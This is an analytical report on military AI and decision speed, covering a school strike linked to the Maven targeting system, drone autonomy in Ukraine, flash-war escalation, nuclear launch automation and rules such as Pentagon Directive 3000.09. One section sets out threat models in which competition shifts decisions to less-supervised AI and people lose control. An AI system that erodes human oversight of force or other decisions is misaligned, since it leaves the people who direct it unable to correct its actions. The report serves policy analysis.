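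Later reports support much of this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said officials ignored alerts in the target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". If so, people overrode the software's warnings, which is the opposite of automation bias.

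But Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that Pentagon investigators had also blamed reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says it apparently played no decisive part in choosing this target.

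It is therefore unclear whether Maven recommended the school or passed on an old entry, whether the last reviewer saw any alert, and how long that review took. These explanations are compatible, because people could have created the error years earlier and software could have helped it lead to a strike before anyone looked again. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

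On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional human rights commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, separately told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, though he gave no figure. His concern is plausible for launchers that may drive away, but a school doesn't move. Washington and its ally also chose the day the war began, so someone could have checked the building the week before. Planners may have wanted to hit everything at once for surprise, but they would then have chosen that pace themselves.

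### Why drones in Ukraine are becoming more autonomous

In Ukraine, drones are taking over part of the pilot's job for a different reason, the loss of radio contact. Most need a continuous radio link to a pilot, and jamming, hills or distance can cut it. The link often fails close to the target, where the drone flies low and the enemy's jammers are strongest. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed while the link still works, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch.

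In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs one or two. These figures are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and both jammers and drones have changed since.

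Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. The cable adds weight and limits range, but the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. It doesn't make the pilot react faster, so its use suggests that the main problem is jamming rather than slow human reactions.

People still do most of the work in drone strikes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a single first-person-view drone strike takes a crew of three to six, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to engage. Target recognition and navigation aids are routine, but the paper finds that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. It says Russia's V2U comes closest, but elsewhere it says Russia already fields "fully autonomous systems", so the boundary is evidently unclear. Once armies have drones that can finish an attack alone, they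 may use them that way for reasons other than speed, including the cost of pilots.

### Competition outside war

Some researchers expect competition to move decisions to AI throughout society. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that companies and militaries will keep and copy whichever AI systems help them compete. Systems that act with less supervision will often be cheaper and faster, so they will spread even if their owners would prefer more control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) add that governments and businesses serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work, people lose bargaining power and may find it harder to correct the change through votes or spending.

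Neither argument depends on an enemy who acts within seconds. A firm can lose customers over several years because its rival's costs are 10% lower. Competitive pressure may even be steadier in business than in war, since firms compete every day and most armies rarely fight. But customers, courts and insurers can punish a firm for careless automation, so the cheapest system doesn't always win.

Software development is an example of how quickly people can move from doing work to directing it. Anthropic disclosed in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by the news site Infobae, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line.

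If an engineer goes from reviewing code for one hour a day to eight, but there is 45 times as much code, each line gets less than a fifth of the review time it used to. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that engineers have lost control. Automated tests can catch many faults, a lot of code is experimental and never reaches a customer, and reviewers can concentrate on the parts that handle passwords or permissions. Engineers can also undo most bad changes, which nobody can do after a missile strike.

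A better test would be to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught nine in ten in 2024 and still do, they have lost little control over that kind of error despite the extra output, but if they now catch three in ten, many of their approvals have become a formality. An air force could run the same test in an exercise by planting schools in the target list.

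## Does machine speed make escalation more likely, and can rules prevent it?

Two highly automated forces have never fought a war against each other, so nobody has direct evidence on the fourth premise, that fights at machine speed escalate before anyone can stop them. The case for it rests on a wargame, an analogy with financial markets, and reasoning about how frightened governments behave. Governments have rules on autonomous weapons, but few deal with speed.

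### The flash crash and flash war

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Federal investigators found that an investment firm had been selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. An algorithm kept the firm's sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began selling them back and forth to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's algorithm sold faster, although hardly anyone new was buying.

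The Chicago exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price steadied and began to climb. Some shares kept falling for several minutes, a few to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Economists still argue about how much the original seller mattered. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted placing fake orders, which American authorities said had contributed to the crash.

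Scharre used the crash as his model for flash war. Suppose one country's patrol drones jam any radar that locks on to them. A rival's coastal battery is programmed to treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire at the drones, and the first country's missiles automatically strike any battery that fires. Each rule looks reasonable to the people who wrote it, but together the rules can turn a radar contact into a strike on the rival's territory within a minute or two. Neither country could have discovered this by testing, because each keeps its rules secret from the other. A third party might also trigger the sequence deliberately, much as Sarao misled other traders with fake orders.

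A financial exchange can halt all its traders at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no one has that power over two countries at war. If one country paused alone for five seconds, its enemy could use that time to act.

The analogy with market flash crashes is also weaker because war is less automated than trading. Trading algorithms already had authority to buy and sell, and they all reacted to the same prices. Most weapons that fire by themselves today are defensive, and shooting down a missile doesn't automatically launch one in return. A flash war would require commanders to automate retaliation too. Missiles and aircraft also take minutes or hours to arrive, which leaves some time to call off the next step, if not the first. Cyber operations are most like trading because nothing physical has to travel.

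### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to study the problem, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game simulated a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many AI-enabled and uncrewed systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some gave them more to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially an opponent's attempt to de-escalate.

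This exploratory exercise doesn't estimate how likely such escalation is. The researchers didn't run the same crisis with slower systems for comparison, and the game's designers had to decide how its imaginary machines would behave. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is more informative because people made that choice. It suggests that commanders may loosen their control when a crisis gets worse, even if they had planned to keep it.

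Some existing drones would make it easy to stop requiring human approval for attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites Anduril's Altius, which can find and track targets by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. If only policy requires that approval, a commander could drop the requirement far faster than an engineer could redesign the weapon.

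### Who gains by striking first?

"When Speed Kills", a 2019 article by Michael Horowitz, examines how autonomous weapons affect deterrence. According to GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he looked at two features of these weapons, greater speed and less human control over battlefield choices. The two can have opposite effects on escalation. Leaders who fear a very quick defeat have more reason to attack first. But leaders also want to control how a war begins and grows, so they may refuse to use weapons that could start or widen one without their approval.

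A simple calculation shows how speed affects the first motive. Suppose a government puts its losses in a war at 60 if it strikes first, 75 if the enemy does, and zero if neither strikes. Striking first lowers its expected losses only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60/75, or 80%. If fast automated weapons make a surprise attack twice as damaging, the loss from being hit first rises to 150 and the threshold falls to 40%. The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to expect an attack.

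The danger in this calculation comes from the advantage of striking first over striking second. A government can reduce that advantage by dispersing its aircraft or hardening its bases, even if the enemy's weapons get no slower.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz distinguishes fast weapons from fast command. Uncrewed aircraft may fight at machine speed on a mission that people have assigned and still supervise. He thinks people are more worried about a regional commander who lets an algorithm choose targets, weapons and sensors for a whole campaign. An accident would then be harder to contain, because software would also be choosing what to do next.

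### Nuclear weapons

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, gives a government its strongest reason not to hurry. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident in this capability have the least reason to automate nuclear decisions. Some of their submarines or mobile missiles will survive no matter how fast an enemy attacks.

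A state without that confidence may fear that a fast conventional attack could kill its leaders or destroy its missiles before anyone gives an order. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the warheads land. It might also delegate launch authority to junior commanders in advance. Horowitz worries most about countries such as North Korea. Russia fits his argument less well, because it has pursued a nuclear-armed underwater drone despite having a large arsenal. He attributes this to Russia seeing itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so relying more on its nuclear ones.

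AI could also weaken second-strike capability directly, by helping an enemy find the missiles and submarines that are supposed to survive. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon, because a mobile launcher can move while the strike is on its way, and tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors with better batteries. He adds that the risk grows if technology advances faster than most experts assumed. In a 2017 survey he cites, the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for machines to do mathematical research by themselves, and it took less than ten. But better software doesn't solve the problem of sending signals through seawater.

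Faster software may make escalation less likely if it gives leaders more time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. If analysts need five minutes to confirm a launch and software needs one, leaders gain four minutes in which another sensor might show that the alarm is false.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That may be too strong, since Petrov's job was to report and his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

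Petrov's doubt was reasonable because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, roughly once in 27 years, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000. An alarm on an ordinary day will then be false about ten times out of eleven. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm will be true about ten times out of eleven. Leaders would be most likely to believe a false alarm when they were already close to war. Training an algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because there are no real nuclear attacks to learn from, though Horowitz points out that human operators also train on simulations.

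He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new system too much, and to shrink as they learn its limits. That may be optimistic for software that changes every few months, because operators may have to learn each new version's weaknesses from scratch.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification and required neither country to change its forces. It left open how much AI could shape the information a leader sees before deciding. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe preparations to launch a counterattack on warning, which would shorten the time for that decision even if Xi made it himself.

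The American position has become less clear. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, and a framework issued with Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 in 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove that person. President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the public rules may no longer include the ban, though Trump also ordered a classified annex. The change isn't good evidence that the United States wants to automate launches. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, says it doesn't want AI deep inside nuclear command.

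### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Under this standard, a person must understand what a weapon will do, decide on each use of force and answer for the result, not just give formal approval. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man would probably fail this test. But governments have never agreed on a definition, and they disagree about whether switching on a defensive system counts as a single decision by the commander or as delegating hundreds of decisions to the machine.

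The main objection to requiring human control is that it takes time. With 29 seconds before a missile hits, the ship in the earlier example could be sunk if its crew had to approve each shot. A government that requires such approval also has to worry that its rivals won't. Trump made this argument in NSPM-11, writing that competitors were using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

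Supporters of human control can answer that people can exercise much of it beforehand, as a captain does when switching a ship's defences to automatic. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, the area in which it operates and how long it runs. The captain could, for instance, let the guns fire only at missiles within ten kilometres and only for the next hour. Such limits work well against missiles at sea but badly in a city, where a person would have to look again before each shot, which would slow the weapon's response.

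### The Pentagon's directive

American policy uses a looser phrase. Directive 3000.09 requires the U.S. Department of Defense to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

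Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The reviewers check that the weapon has passed realistic tests or that such tests are planned, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. They also check that it will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing.

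That requirement is the closest thing in the directive to a trading pause, although it applies only to American weapons. The military must also test for unexpected behaviour, but it can't test how its software would interact with an enemy's real software, and that interaction is what could start a flash war.

The directive is least strict when time pressure is greatest. Supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review if they target only objects such as missiles and drones, not people, and defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that are time-critical or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption is sensible because a missile gives the crew little time to respond and has nobody inside. But the Patriot shootdowns show that a defensive system can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need,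 and the directive doesn't cover cyber operations.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, and weapons that pass the senior review may attack without an operator's approval.

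### The missing revision

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a further review every year. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it.

Horowitz, who worked on the policy's previous update at the Pentagon, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. He knows the policy well, but he is also judging whether his own work will last. Trump asked for systems that people can monitor and correct, which is compatible with the existing rules. But he also asked for faster adoption and fewer barriers, which officials could use to justify a shorter review.

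Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is mainly to build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, which suggests that cost is at least as much a reason for the change as reaction time.

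Congress could put some of the limits into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules for military AI. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. When NOTUS wrote about the bill, it had not reached the Senate floor, and its drafters hadn't explained what an appropriate level would be. A separate measure in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive's review.

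The nuclear clause would deal with speed directly by making a launch wait for a person. The reporting clauses would help Congress learn from mistakes but wouldn't slow anything down. Even clear rules work only if people follow them. In an October report, a congressional watchdog found that some military AI projects did not closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

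### The Geneva conference

International talks have produced even less. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most participating countries backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Halfway through that week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

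The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the final night of the talks. At about 2:00 a.m. it still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30. The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including those two countries.

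Supporters could now write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. A treaty without them could still influence their allies and arms exports, but it would do little to reduce the fear that a major rival will automate first.

### Which measures would slow a fight down?

A military could automate self-defense but require a person to approve any attack in return. In the example of the drones and the coastal battery, an officer would then have to approve the missile strike on the battery, which would end the chain of automatic responses. The delay would do fairly little harm, because a ship that has just shot down a missile no longer needs to act within seconds. A country could adopt this rule without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although it would give up some chances to hit launchers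 before they moved.

Other agreements would help people understand an incident after it happens. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 deal in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for close encounters and met regularly to discuss them. If a drone fired by mistake, officers on both sides would have an established way to explain it. Sixty countries have also endorsed a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI. These measures rely on people having time to talk, so they could stop a crisis that unfolds over hours or days but not an exchange that lasts seconds.

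A treaty limiting speed itself would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change the setting after the inspectors left.
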